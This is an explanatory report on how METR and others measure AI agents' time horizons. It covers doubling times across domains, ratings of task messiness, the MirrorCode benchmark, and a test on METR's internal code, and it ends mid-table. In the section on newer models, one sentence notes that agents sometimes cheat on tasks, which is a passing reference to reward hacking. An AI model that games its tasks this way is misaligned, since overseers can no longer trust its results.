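METR also suggests measuring how fast an AI completes tasks on its own, or how much it raises a person's productivity. These measures may matter more economically than a time horizon when longer tasks are no harder for models. An AI that answers a question about a day of security footage in one minute could save hours of work, even if a five-minute clip would be no easier for it. Measuring the time saved would require data on the model's speed and running cost, and on human completion times, which video benchmarks still lack.

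## Whether other domains improve as fast as software

AI agents can be far worse at one kind of task than another and still improve at both equally fast. Checking whether they do requires comparing doubling times, but the published ones cover different years and rely on human task times of very uneven quality. Most come from studies of a single domain. METR's July 2025 study compared several domains, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) did something similar for paid work. In the latter, experienced workers rated the answers of 41 language models to thousands of text-based tasks from 22 families of occupations.

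| Domain | Doubling time | Period | Source of human task times | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, METR suite | 6.4 months (196 days) | 2019–2025 | Mostly timed attempts | Strong |
| Software, METR suite | 4.3 months (131 days) | 2023–2025 | Mostly timed attempts | Good |
| Software, METR suite | 2.9 months (89 days) | 2024–2025 | Mostly estimates for the longest tasks | Fair, few models |
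| SWE-bench Verified | 2.3 months (70 days) | Late 2023–2024 | Annotators' estimates | Weak, probably too fast |
| Science questions, contest mathematics and programming | 2 to 6 months | To mid-2025 | From experts' times to rules of thumb | Weak singly, better as a group |
| Mock AIME alone | About 3 months | To mid-2025 | Exam time divided by a rule | Weak |
| Project Euler | 2.5 months (75 days) | March 2025–March 2026 | Five fastest solvers | Fair, 50 problems |
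| Cybersecurity, Peters | About 5 months | 2019–2025 | Mostly estimates made with AI help | Weak |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research | 9.8 months | 2019–2026 | Estimates calibrated by professionals | Fair |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 2024–2026 | Estimates calibrated by professionals | Fair |
| Cybersecurity, AISI (80% horizon) | 4.7 months | Late 2024–early 2026 | Timed experts for over a third | Fair |
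| Computer use | "Similar" to software | To mid-2025 | Lengths of demonstrations and recordings | Weak, slope assumed |
| Driving, Tesla FSD | About 20 months | To mid-2025 | Distance at assumed speeds | Weak, one company |
| Text-based job tasks, Mertens and colleagues | 2.7 months | Mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | Workers' own estimates | Weak, nearly flat slope |

### Comparing the same years

Time horizons on software tasks began growing faster after 2024, so a fair comparison between software and another domain must cover the same years. Lyptus's doubling time for cybersecurity is about one and a half times that of software since 2019, and about twice that of software since 2024. AISI's figure also suggests slower growth in cybersecurity than in software. Some of this difference may come from the token limits in the cybersecurity tests, which seem to hold back newer models more than older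 ones.

Mathematics appears to be keeping pace with software. During the year that the Project Euler data cover, the time horizon METR measured on software tasks rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 97 days. The Project Euler horizon doubled faster, every 75 days, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's software horizon alone is consistent with a software doubling time of about 57 to 150 days.

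The other comparisons from July 2025 use an outdated figure for software. METR then estimated that software's doubling time was about four months, in the middle of the group. It now estimates a doubling time of less than three months since 2024, which is towards the fast end. The figures for science questions and contest programming still end in mid-2025, so it is unclear whether those domains have accelerated too.

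The estimated doubling time of 89 days is uncertain. METR obtained 109 days with its older task suite, and the 89-day figure predates METR's March 2026 correction. Lowering the latest horizons by 20% would lengthen the doubling time by roughly five days.

### A gap in level and a gap in rate

A domain with horizons 50 times shorter than those in software is log₂ 50, or 5.6, doublings behind. If horizons in both domains double every four months, the slower domain will reach software's present level in about 23 months, which is consistent with METR's finding that computer use was about two years behind. The delay would be 3.3 years if both doubled every seven months, and less than a year and a half if both doubled every 89 days.

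If the rates differ, the gap itself changes. The table below assumes that software starts 50 times ahead and doubles every four months.

| Doubling time of the domain behind | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Time to reach software's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25 times | 12.5 times | 17 months |
| 4 months | 50 times | 50 times | 23 months |
| 6 months | 100 times | 200 times | 2.8 years |
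| 20 months | about 260 times | about 1,400 times | 9.4 years |

In the last row, software completes three doublings a year and the other domain 0.6, so the gap widens about fivefold each year.

Kwa and colleagues use OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes, to compare the effects of a shorter horizon and a longer doubling time. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about eight doublings longer than o1's. At the past doubling time of 218 days, models would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's horizon were really half as long, one more doubling would be needed, which would add 0.6 years. If the doubling time were twice as long, the delay would be another 4.8 years. METR's estimate of o1's horizon would have to be about 250 times too high to cause the same delay.

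Opus 4.6 is less than four doublings from a one-month horizon in software, but the 19-minute horizon inferred for Claude Opus 4.8 on computer-use tasks is nine doublings away. An error in the doubling time therefore shifts the forecast for computer use much more, and the evidence about the doubling time is much poorer for computer use than for software.

In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Its software horizon was about two hours, roughly 60 times as long, but it would take a second measurement to tell whether the gap is closing.

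The 2026 scores allow a rough second estimate of how fast computer use is improving. The best horizon was just under two minutes in spring 2025. The inferred horizons in mid-2026 are 19 minutes for Opus 4.8 and about an hour for Claude Opus 5, which implies a doubling every three to four months. This is close to the software rate, but the evidence is weak because the two dates involve different benchmarks and different kinds of human times. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, from November 2026, still cites METR's 2025 comparison for computer use.

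### Why a short doubling time can mean slow progress

Agents improved much more slowly on job tasks than on software, even though the doubling time of 2.7 months for job tasks is close to the one for software. Success on job tasks falls only slightly as the tasks get longer, so a small gain in success produces many doublings of the time horizon, as in the video benchmarks.

Mertens and colleagues found that, on job tasks, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27. This is a slope of 0.08 per doubling of length, far below the 0.25 that METR requires for a meaningful horizon. Each time the horizon doubles, the log-odds of success at a given task length rise by the slope, so one doubling every 2.7 months adds 0.36 a year on the job tasks. METR's software trend since 2024 has a slope of 0.6 and adds about 2.5 a year. At these rates, a model's success rate on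 tasks where it now succeeds half the time would rise in a year to 59% for job tasks and 92% for software. Mertens and colleagues calculate a flatter slope from METR's data, equivalent to 0.33 per doubling, but software would still reach 79%.

The two measures of progress disagree more when answers are held to a stricter standard. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's, the time horizon doubled every 1.6 months, but the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. For minimally sufficient answers, the time horizon doubled more slowly, and the failure rate halved in 2.2 to 2.8 years. Disengagements per hour in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) halved about every 20 months. Judged by doubling time, AI thus improved faster on job tasks than on software, but judged by failure rate, it improved more slowly on job tasks than Tesla's system did at driving.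 Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure speed by the change in success rates.

Even within one domain, some doublings of the time horizon can also require less improvement in ability than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty on METR's suite barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and the best models' time horizons rose through most of that range between early 2023 and late 2024. This may explain some of software's apparent acceleration, but it cannot explain the later rise from one hour to 12. It is unclear whether computer tasks have a similar range, which would make their recent growth look faster than it was.

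Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the models' estimated ability directly when the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty. On METR's suite, a rescaled version of this ability score almost matches METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The score does not depend on accurate human times, but its unit depends on the tasks, so the score alone would not show whether models improve as fast at driving as at programming.

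### The case for a common rate

In every domain METR could measure, the growth of time horizons was consistent with a steady exponential or slightly faster. Doubling times for software, mathematics and science questions were fairly similar, even though the benchmarks had different authors and METR obtained the human times in different ways. A common cause is plausible, since developers use the same general-purpose models for all these tasks.

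Mertens and colleagues provide some support from outside the usual benchmarks, finding that newer models brought similar improvements in nearly all the job families. This comparison uses success rates, so the flat slope does not undermine it. METR likewise found similar trends on the more and less messy halves of its longer software tasks.

However, a domain can keep improving at a steady exponential rate and still improve more slowly than software. Tesla's FSD also fits an exponential, but its doubling time is several times longer than software's. A moderate slowdown would also be hard to detect, because each benchmark has only a handful of record-setting models.

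METR concluded that horizons of seconds to minutes may grow to days or weeks within five years. To grow from one or two minutes to between two working days and a working week in that time, a domain's horizon would have to double every five to seven months. At Tesla's rate, it would double only three times in five years, an eightfold increase.

Tesla's slow progress is also hard to interpret. FSD is the only specialised system among these trends, the only one that has to control a vehicle, and the only one with data from everyday use. Any of these differences could explain the slow rate. If everyday use is the reason, progress with office software might also be slow outside benchmarks. If the reason is specific to Tesla, its rate is a poor guide to other domains.

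### When errors in human times change the rate

If every human time is off by the same factor, the estimated time horizons shift, but how fast they grow does not change. The growth rate is also distorted if that factor grows or shrinks with task length.

METR's January note argues that even such errors would hardly change the long-run software trend, because the task times span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. If the longest times were too high by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the measured doubling time would be only about 7% too short. Typical times on LiveCodeBench span a factor of five, or 2.3 doublings, so the same error would make the doubling time more than 40% too short.

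The AIME figure is especially fragile, because METR's correction for contestants who fail widens the range of times from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. Without the correction, the doubling time would be around seven months instead of three. METR did not correct its software times in this way, so the two rates look similar partly because METR calculated them differently.

A similar correction would probably make software look faster too, because baseliners failed most often on the long tasks. Time spent on instructions probably also makes the measured trend look slower than it is. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This inflates the measured length of short tasks, and therefore the horizons of weak models, much more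 than it inflates the length of long tasks.

The recent software rate is less robust than the long-run one. From GPT-4o, at about five minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, the horizon doubled six times. Estimates at the top of that range depend on long tasks, most of which lack timed attempts. If the estimated lengths of those tasks are double the true lengths, only five of the doublings are real, and the doubling time since 2024 is about 107 days instead of 89. METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that such an error could distort the acceleration seen in 2025, according to the January note.

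### Benchmarks chosen and trained for progress

Researchers rarely build a benchmark if they expect models to make no progress on it for ten years. METR says that it, like most developers, mainly writes tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one or two years. It finds it plausible that benchmarks in general come from domains where progress is about to happen. This selection would bias the measured rate of improvement upward, because domains where models are not improving are less likely to have a benchmark.

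The choice of benchmarks could strongly affect the measured doubling times. With a logistic slope of 0.6 and tasks of equal length, the time horizon must double 7.3 times for a score to rise from 10% to 90%. If that takes two years, the doubling time is 3.3 months. If benchmark developers favour tasks that they expect models to master about that quickly, they will keep finding doubling times of a few months, whatever the rate in the domain as a whole. METR also required public scores for many leading models, which probably favoured benchmarks that companies were already trying to improve on.

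Some benchmark developers select tasks because current models fail them. Kwa and colleagues cite HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers filtered questions against the best models of the time. This filtering makes models' ability look too low at first. Later models were not used in the filtering, so they score relatively better, and improvement looks faster than it is. METR tried to avoid this in its own suite and wrote the SWAA tasks without looking at models' results.

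Automatic scoring creates a different bias, because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. This training makes time horizons longer on benchmarks than on real work. If the amount of training stays the same, the gap is roughly constant and the measured growth rate is still accurate. If the amount increases, as it has since 2024, the gap widens with each new model and the measured growth rate is too high as well. METR does not know whether benchmarks and real tasks differ by a constant factor or in their growth rates.

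The same training may have given software a temporary boost. Kwa and colleagues thought the gains of 2024 and 2025 might have come from easy, one-time improvements, but that further training would more likely speed up growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. As of September 2026, METR's page of current figures reports no evidence of slowing, but the suite can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

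### Too few slow domains

Among the domains with short horizons, METR had a usable trend only for computer use. It therefore could not say whether domains that start far behind tend to catch up, stay equally far behind or stagnate. The sample also omits most of the skills needed in management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Adding more mathematics or programming benchmarks would make the estimate of the average rate of improvement more precise but would not fill this gap.

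AI can surpass humans at one task many years before a similar-looking one. METR notes that a chess program surpassed the best humans in 1997, while Go took until 2016 and poker until 2017 to 2019. Someone who looked only at chess in the late 1990s would have had little idea how long Go would take.

The omission matters most for forecasts of automation. METR expects the date when AI can automate a whole field, such as AI research, to depend on the last skills that models acquire. If the time horizon for one necessary skill doubles every 20 months, a fast average growth rate across the measured domains is little help in predicting that date.

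## Ratings of task messiness and their effect on success

Two software tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and tasks that are unexpectedly hard for one agent tend to be so for others. Kwa and colleagues measured this using the excess success rate, which is how far success on a task departs from what its length alone predicts. The average correlation in this rate between pairs of agents was 0.38, but it would be close to zero if only length mattered. Errors in the human task times explain some of the correlation, since a task whose recorded time is too short looks unexpectedly hard for every agent. METR suspected that much of the rest came from messiness, the untidy features of real work that benchmarks usually leave out.

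The idea of rating messiness came partly from reading records of failed attempts. Agents did badly when they could not tell whether they were on the right track. Two of the hardest tasks for their length require the agent to work out a hidden function when every probe is costly. Agents also rarely looked for information before acting. In one task, the instructions point to a file that documents a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error. In a security task, they tried one text encoding after another and never ran the standard command that identifies the encoding.

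### Sixteen yes-or-no factors

METR drew up 16 messiness factors, which are features it expected to make tasks harder for agents and to be more common in real work than in its own tasks. The grouping in the table is only for convenience.

| Group | Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and scoring | No provided verification | The agent cannot check its answer or score along the way without real effort |
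| | Non-explicit scoring description | The instructions leave out part of how scoring works, and this makes the best course of action uncertain |
| | Implicit generalisability required | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless for its evident purpose, and the scoring checks for this |
| | Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone does not settle the score |
| Irreversible mistakes | Resource limited | Success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses |
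| | Not easily resettable | The agent cannot easily return to the starting state |
| | Irreversible mistakes available | A weak practitioner has more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work |
| Changing or adversarial surroundings | Dynamic environment | The surroundings change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing |
| | Difficult counterfactuals | It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect |
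| | Suboptimal behaviour exploited | Opposing agents or programs take advantage of weaknesses |
| | Real-time coordination | The agent must coordinate with others in real time or manage several processes at once |
| Novelty and information seeking | Information seeking required | The agent must find out something it could not know beforehand |
| | Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property is a major source of the difficulty |
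| | Real-life source | The task comes from a real problem or represents a complete real job, and nobody has simplified it |
| | Self-modification required | The agent must change part of itself, build itself a tool or create data for doing so |
| | Self-improvement required | The agent must permanently improve its own performance on a wide range of tasks |

An agent faces difficult counterfactuals if, for example, it has to speed up a network of computers that occasionally slows down for unrelated reasons, because it cannot easily tell whether it caused a slowdown. For implicit generalisability, METR's example is a request to train a small language model to a stated accuracy. A model that took a minute to produce each token could meet that request and still be useless.

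Two contractors and one researcher at METR marked whether each factor was present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present, so it can range from 0 to 16. The raters did not score the SWAA tasks.

The messiness score adds up the factors with equal weight, although some of them overlap. A task that allows only three guesses has a limited resource, may be hard to reset and may make an irreversible mistake likely, so one rule can earn it three points. The score also ignores how severe each factor is, so a task set in constantly changing surroundings gets one point for them, however fast they change.

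The rated tasks have a mean messiness score of 3.2, and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. Some of the factors are rare or absent in the METR software suite, because a program scores every task, no task involves working with or against another autonomous agent, and very few tasks heavily penalize a single mistake.

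### What one point of messiness costs

On HCAST tasks, agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the tasks' messiness scores and excess success rates (the observed rate minus the rate predicted from length). The line falls by 0.081 for each additional point of messiness. Messiness accounts for about a quarter of the variation in excess success between tasks (R² = 0.251), and the rest comes from features that the score does not capture, errors in the human completion times, and chance.

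The paper defines excess success in two ways. The caption of the plot that shows this line defines it as the observed success rate minus the predicted rate. An appendix on the correlation between agents defines it as that difference divided by the predicted rate. The calculations below use the caption's definition because it applies to the line, so excess success falls by 8.1 percentage points for each point of messiness.

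Whether excess success is defined as a difference or a ratio matters most for hard tasks. If the success rate predicted from task length is 50%, one additional messiness point lowers it to 42% using the difference and 46% using the ratio. If the predicted rate is 20%, it falls to 12% using the difference and 18% using the ratio.

One point of messiness reduces an agent's predicted success by 8 points, about as much as making the task 1.5 times as long. With a slope of 0.6, predicted success falls from 50% to 42% when a task becomes 0.54 doublings longer. This equivalence holds only near 50%. The logistic curve is flatter near 90%, so a fall from 90% to 82% corresponds to a task 2.2 times as long.

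The true effect of messiness may be smaller than the measured one. METR chose the messiness factors partly because it had seen agents struggle with them, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this would exaggerate the relation between messiness and failure for the models of that time. They expect messiness to predict failure less well for models released much earlier or later.

Errors in the human task times could also exaggerate the penalty for messiness. Messier tasks tend to be longer, and the recorded times are most likely to be too short for long tasks, which many baseliners failed. Agents may therefore seem to do worse than expected on messy tasks only because those tasks take humans longer than METR recorded.

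### Why the line cannot be extended to a research paper

The table extrapolates the penalty in two ways to estimate how agents would do on real work with a messiness score of 9 to 15. Both start with an agent that has a 50% chance of success on a task of average messiness, then increase the messiness while keeping the task's length the same. The first subtracts 8.1 percentage points for each added point of messiness. The second treats each added point as making the task about 1.5 times as long (1.46 before rounding) and reads the success rate off METR's curve.

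| Messiness score | Success on a straight line | Success on METR's curve | Equivalent increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 (mean) | 50% | 50% | None |
| 5 | 35% | 36% | 2 times |
| 8 (highest in the suite) | 11% | 17% | 6 times |
| 9 | 3% | 13% | 9 times |
| 12 | −21% | 5% | 28 times |
| 15 | −46% | 2% | 86 times |

The two methods nearly agree at a score of 5, where METR has many tasks. At 9 they differ by a factor of four, and at slightly higher scores the straight line predicts negative success rates. The curve avoids impossible values, but neither method has data to support it above 8. Kwa and colleagues call their line a linear approximation meant to convey roughly how large the effect is.

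A score of 15 requires factors that the suite almost entirely lacks, so a better choice of curve would not solve the problem. The 8.1 points are an average over the factors that HCAST tasks do have, such as a need to look for information. They don't show how much an agent's success rate would fall if it had to negotiate with colleagues or have its work judged by an expert reader. Factors may also reinforce each other. An agent that cannot check its work is much worse off if its mistakes are also irreversible, yet the score adds one point for each factor. Or one more complication may not make an already messy task much harder.

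### Whether agents improve as fast on messier tasks

A constant penalty for messiness would matter far less for forecasts than slower progress on messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half and tracked success on each over time.

On tasks that take people less than an hour, agents' success rate rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. Success was lower on the messier half throughout, but METR found no sign that progress on it was much slower or had plateaued.

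This result is reassuring only for mildly messy tasks. The messiness scores cover half of the possible range, and very few short tasks have high ones, so the messier half of the tasks under an hour must be mostly tasks with only a few messiness factors. Most of the really messy tasks are long, and early models completed hardly any long tasks, so a trend on really messy tasks is hard to see. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 scored zero on the whole messier half.

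Equal gains in percentage points also need not mean equal growth in the time horizon. With a slope of 0.6, the horizon must double 3.7 times for success on a given set of tasks to rise from 10% to 50%, but only 2.8 times for it to rise from 30% to 70%. If the messier half started at 10% and the other half at 30%, the horizon for the messier half would have grown faster. Other starting points could give a different answer.

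METR chose the messiness factors because the models of early 2025 struggled with them. If this had any effect, it should have made those models look worse on the messier half of the tasks, and the trend there look slower. METR saw no such slowdown, which makes its finding somewhat more convincing within the range it covers.

Critics doubt that the result holds for real jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to the differences from real tasks that METR itself lists, including automatic scoring and unchanging surroundings, and concludes that the benchmark is almost no guide to whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, because METR can use the ratings to measure the effect of some of these differences, though not of those that none of its tasks have. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is far messier than benchmarks and that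 the gap between the two is widening. Data could settle whether the gap is widening, but he relies largely on figures from inside OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. METR's curve, drawn through the middle of these two ranges, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The doubling time is therefore five months, longer than the 89 days METR found for software since 2024 but shorter than the long-run figure of 196 days.

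The same calculation gives a very different result at 80% success, the level Naam emphasises. The horizon grows only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the slope flattens from 0.69 to 0.46. These values are fragile because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they suggest that Naam's conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

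It is also unclear whether messiness causes the slow growth. In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. METR's raters might well have given the monitoring tasks a point for messiness, because a training run changes whether or not the agent acts, yet agents did best on these tasks. They may have done better simply because monitoring tasks are shorter.

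### A task that got harder for people and easier for an agent

METR also tried to make one task messier. In the original HCAST task, the agent searches documents in a collection of folders to answer a question such as "According to the AR report, how many tasks did the best-performing agent complete?" For the new version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "my_file". It also removed the name of the report from the question and told the agent only that the answer was somewhere in the folders.

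| Version | Success rate of OpenAI's o1 | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes |
| Scrambled names | 50% | 53 minutes |

People took more than twice as long, but o1 did better. Based on task length alone, with a slope of 0.6, its success rate should have dropped from 34% to about 21%.

The wording of the question explains this result. In the original version, o1 often searched the files for the exact phrase "AR report". The document uses the name "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed. When the question left out the misleading name, o1 searched more broadly and found the document more often. METR changed the file names and the question together, so the experiment does not show the effect of scrambled names alone. The scrambled names may well have hurt o1 less than the new wording helped it.

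Kwa and colleagues also ran the agent only about a hundred times. If that is the total for both versions, a 16-point difference could easily be chance. The human result is easier to believe, since people rely on file names to decide where to look, while a program can quickly search the contents of every file.

None of the 16 factors clearly covers uninformative file names. The original task already required searching for information, so the scrambled version might get the same messiness score, even though it took people twice as long. Features that sound difficult to people also may not reliably predict what is difficult for an agent.

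### About 25 features tested on newer models

In 2026, an analyst with access to METR's tasks looked for features that would explain why recent agents are so much better at some tasks than others. The method resembled METR's, except that a language model rated the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explored the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the tools an agent would have, then judged whether the task had each of about 25 features. Like METR, the analyst measured difficulty as the difference between observed success and the success that task length predicts, here averaged over four recent models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI.

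Many of the features correspond to popular explanations of what agents do well. Some concern feedback, such as whether an agent can easily check its exact score any number of times or recover from a mistake. Others concern originality, such as whether the task needs an idea that isn't already on the internet. One is whether the task resembles those that companies train models on, and another is whether a team of experts could finish it in under a tenth of the time one expert needs.

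The analysis found almost no evidence that the rated features affect success. Before running it on all the tasks, the analyst had named three combinations of features as the most promising. Their effects were small, and one was the opposite of what the analyst expected. Among the rest, only one feature reached statistical significance, and only barely, on one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches whose steps it already knows.

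The analyst still believes that agents have large and systematic strengths, and mostly blames the data and the method. All the tasks are software work that a program can score, so they may be too similar for the contrast to show. Some of the features are vague, and the analyst checked GPT-5.4's ratings on only a limited number of tasks. A yes-or-no answer also loses information about how much originality a task needs. The success rates contain errors too, because an agent that cheats scores zero even on a task it could have done honestly, and a few tasks depend on websites that have changed since people were timed on them. Several features may also matter in combination, which testing them one at a time would miss.

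That last explanation could reconcile the result with METR's. If the 16 messiness factors were independent and contributed equally to the R² of 0.251, each would have a correlation of only about 0.13 with excess success. With some 160 tasks, chance produces correlations of more than 0.15 in either direction about one time in twenty, and correcting for tests of 25 features raises the threshold for significance to about 0.24. Sixteen weak effects can add up to a detectable one even though a study of this size would detect none of them separately.

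The models are also newer. METR's 2025 analysis of messiness used models that failed about half the tasks or more, so there were many failures to explain. By 2026, the best agents completed most of the suite, and the remaining failures may be due more to faulty tasks or mistimed baselines. The kind of messiness METR rated may also have become less of an obstacle.

### Why longer tasks are harder at all

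The question of messiness rests on a more basic one, which is why agents do worse on long tasks. Training is part of the reason, since short tasks are easier to write and cheaper to run, so models practise on more of them. This does not explain what about a long task makes an agent fail, and researchers have proposed several answers.

- *Longer tasks need more judgement.* A one-minute programming task may ask for a short function with an obvious right answer. An eight-hour task involves choices of design, and a month's work usually includes conversations with the people who want the result. On this view, length is partly a stand-in for messiness, which fits METR's finding that its messier tasks are longer.

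- *Longer tasks need more specialised skills.* Many of METR's longest tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that call for know-how a person can't easily look up. Current models know a lot about both fields, so this is a weak explanation for METR's results. It could matter more in occupations about which less has been written.

- *More steps give an agent more chances to make a fatal mistake.* The simplest version assumes a constant failure rate, as in the exponential curve that Holmes and Schmitt fitted to Project Euler. In some data, however, agents fail less often per unit of time as a task goes on. A constant rate also leaves open why agents have much shorter horizons in some domains than in others.

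- *An agent's own record leads it astray.* A model continues the text in front of it, and after many hours most of that text is its own work, mistakes included. It may then carry on in the manner of an agent that makes mistakes. It is also working with far longer records than most of those it saw in training.

- *Agents manage time and resources badly.* A five-minute script needs no plan, but eight hours of machine learning experiments require decisions about what to try first and when to give up. Models are poor at estimating how long their own actions take and often persist with an approach that isn't working.

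METR's review of failed attempts is relevant to the last two. Kwa and colleagues categorized 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 cases, compared with two for o1. o1 gave up early or submitted without checking in 16 cases, compared with eight for GPT-4. Being trapped by earlier mistakes seems to have been much less common with o1, while stopping too soon made up a larger share of its failures. The comparison is loose because o1 failed on harder tasks, which may be why it gave up so often.

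These explanations lead to different predictions about a very long task with no messiness. If judgement is the main obstacle, an agent should do well on it, but if the number of steps is the obstacle, the agent should fail however clear the instructions are.

### Weeks of work to an exact specification

MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR funded and developed with Epoch AI, has tasks close to this description. An agent has to rewrite an existing program without seeing the original code or using the internet. Its version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. The 25 target programs include data tools, interpreters for programming languages, and cryptography software. Because the original program defines the right output in every case, there is hardly any room for judgement about the result.

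*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presents its first results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The best-documented case is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

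That is between 80 and 680 hours of work, at 40 hours a week. An agent with a slope of 0.6 and the 12-hour horizon METR estimated for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 16% chance of completing an 80-hour task and a 3% chance of completing a 680-hour one. A single success would therefore not be very surprising if the task were at the lower end of the range, especially from a newer model, but it would be if the task were at the upper end. The estimate of the human time is too wide to tell which is the case.

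Strictly speaking, the gotree attempt also failed, because even the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and missed an unusual case in a rarely used command. Epoch AI treats this as near-perfect, which is reasonable for judging what the agent can do, but METR's time horizons depend on whether the agent passes or fails each task.

Another possible explanation is that models remembered the original programs' code, which is open source and was probably in their training data. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models could recite them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. This suggests that recall was not the main reason for success, though it could still have helped.

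METR has offered two explanations for why agents do better on MirrorCode than on its usual suite: the specification is precise and checkable, and companies already train models on similar tasks. The results can't distinguish between them, because precise, checkable tasks are also the easiest for companies to train on.

The structure of the work may also matter. A toolkit with 40 commands is partly a collection of smaller jobs. Divided evenly, 80 to 680 hours is 2 to 17 hours per command, much closer to the horizons METR has measured. The commands share code and have to work together, so the project is more connected than a set of separate exercises, but less connected than a long search for a single fault. An agent can also use the tests to find which parts are wrong and repair them one by one.

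Agents have also done better than their measured horizons would suggest on other projects with clear specifications. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by a member of METR's staff, cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a very large game to run on another system. These projects would take people weeks or months, though the agents' results were imperfect. Such examples are chosen because they are impressive, and nobody has published how many similar attempts failed, so they show what agents can do but not how often they succeed.

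MirrorCode has a fixed set of tasks, and agents have not completed all of them. For its leaderboard, Epoch AI uses the 15 medium and large programs and asks agents to write each in two programming languages, generally Go and the much less common Ada. An agent gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt. The token limit is 4,000 times the one in AISI's cybersecurity tests, so some of the difference between MirrorCode and shorter benchmarks could come from the budget alone. In an earlier test without a time limit, one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

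In November 2026, METR added tasks at the other extreme, which call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation would have many of the messiness factors, since the designer has no test to run and can follow every instruction without producing anything a researcher would want. The contrast with gotree supports the view that judgement matters more than length. To measure how much more, METR would need tasks that take people equally long and differ only in how precisely they specify the result.

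## Project knowledge and human review of the work

An experienced employee knows things about a project that the task description leaves out, and the work counts as finished only when a colleague accepts it. Neither condition applies in METR's software suite, where tasks are self-contained and scored by a program. An agent that can do a benchmark task may therefore fail at an equally long and precisely specified job inside an organisation.

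### METR's test on its own code

Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced employees know about a project that is not in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. Someone who maintains a software package may guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

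One test of how much context matters used five recent issues (reports of a fault or requests for a change) from one of METR's internal code repositories. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, so there were six tasks. METR's staff had resolved the issues as part of their jobs, and nobody had picked them for being easy to score. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each task, usually five times per model. Outside contractors attempted four of the six.

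The repository's maintainers then graded the results as if they were reviewing a colleague's code. A score of 1 meant they could merge the code (add it to the project) as it was, and 0.75 meant it had small blemishes but was still acceptable. Code that needed minor changes first got 0.25, and code that needed a fundamental rewrite got 0. Grading also seems to require context, since different maintainers' scores correlated at 88 to 91%, but contractors' scores at only 50 to 60%.

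| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Average scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Issue 9, part 1 | 235 min | Not timed | None | 0, 0, 0 |
| Issue 9, part 2 | 5 min | 69 min | 1 | 0, 1, 0.85 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | Not timed | None | 0, 0, 0 |
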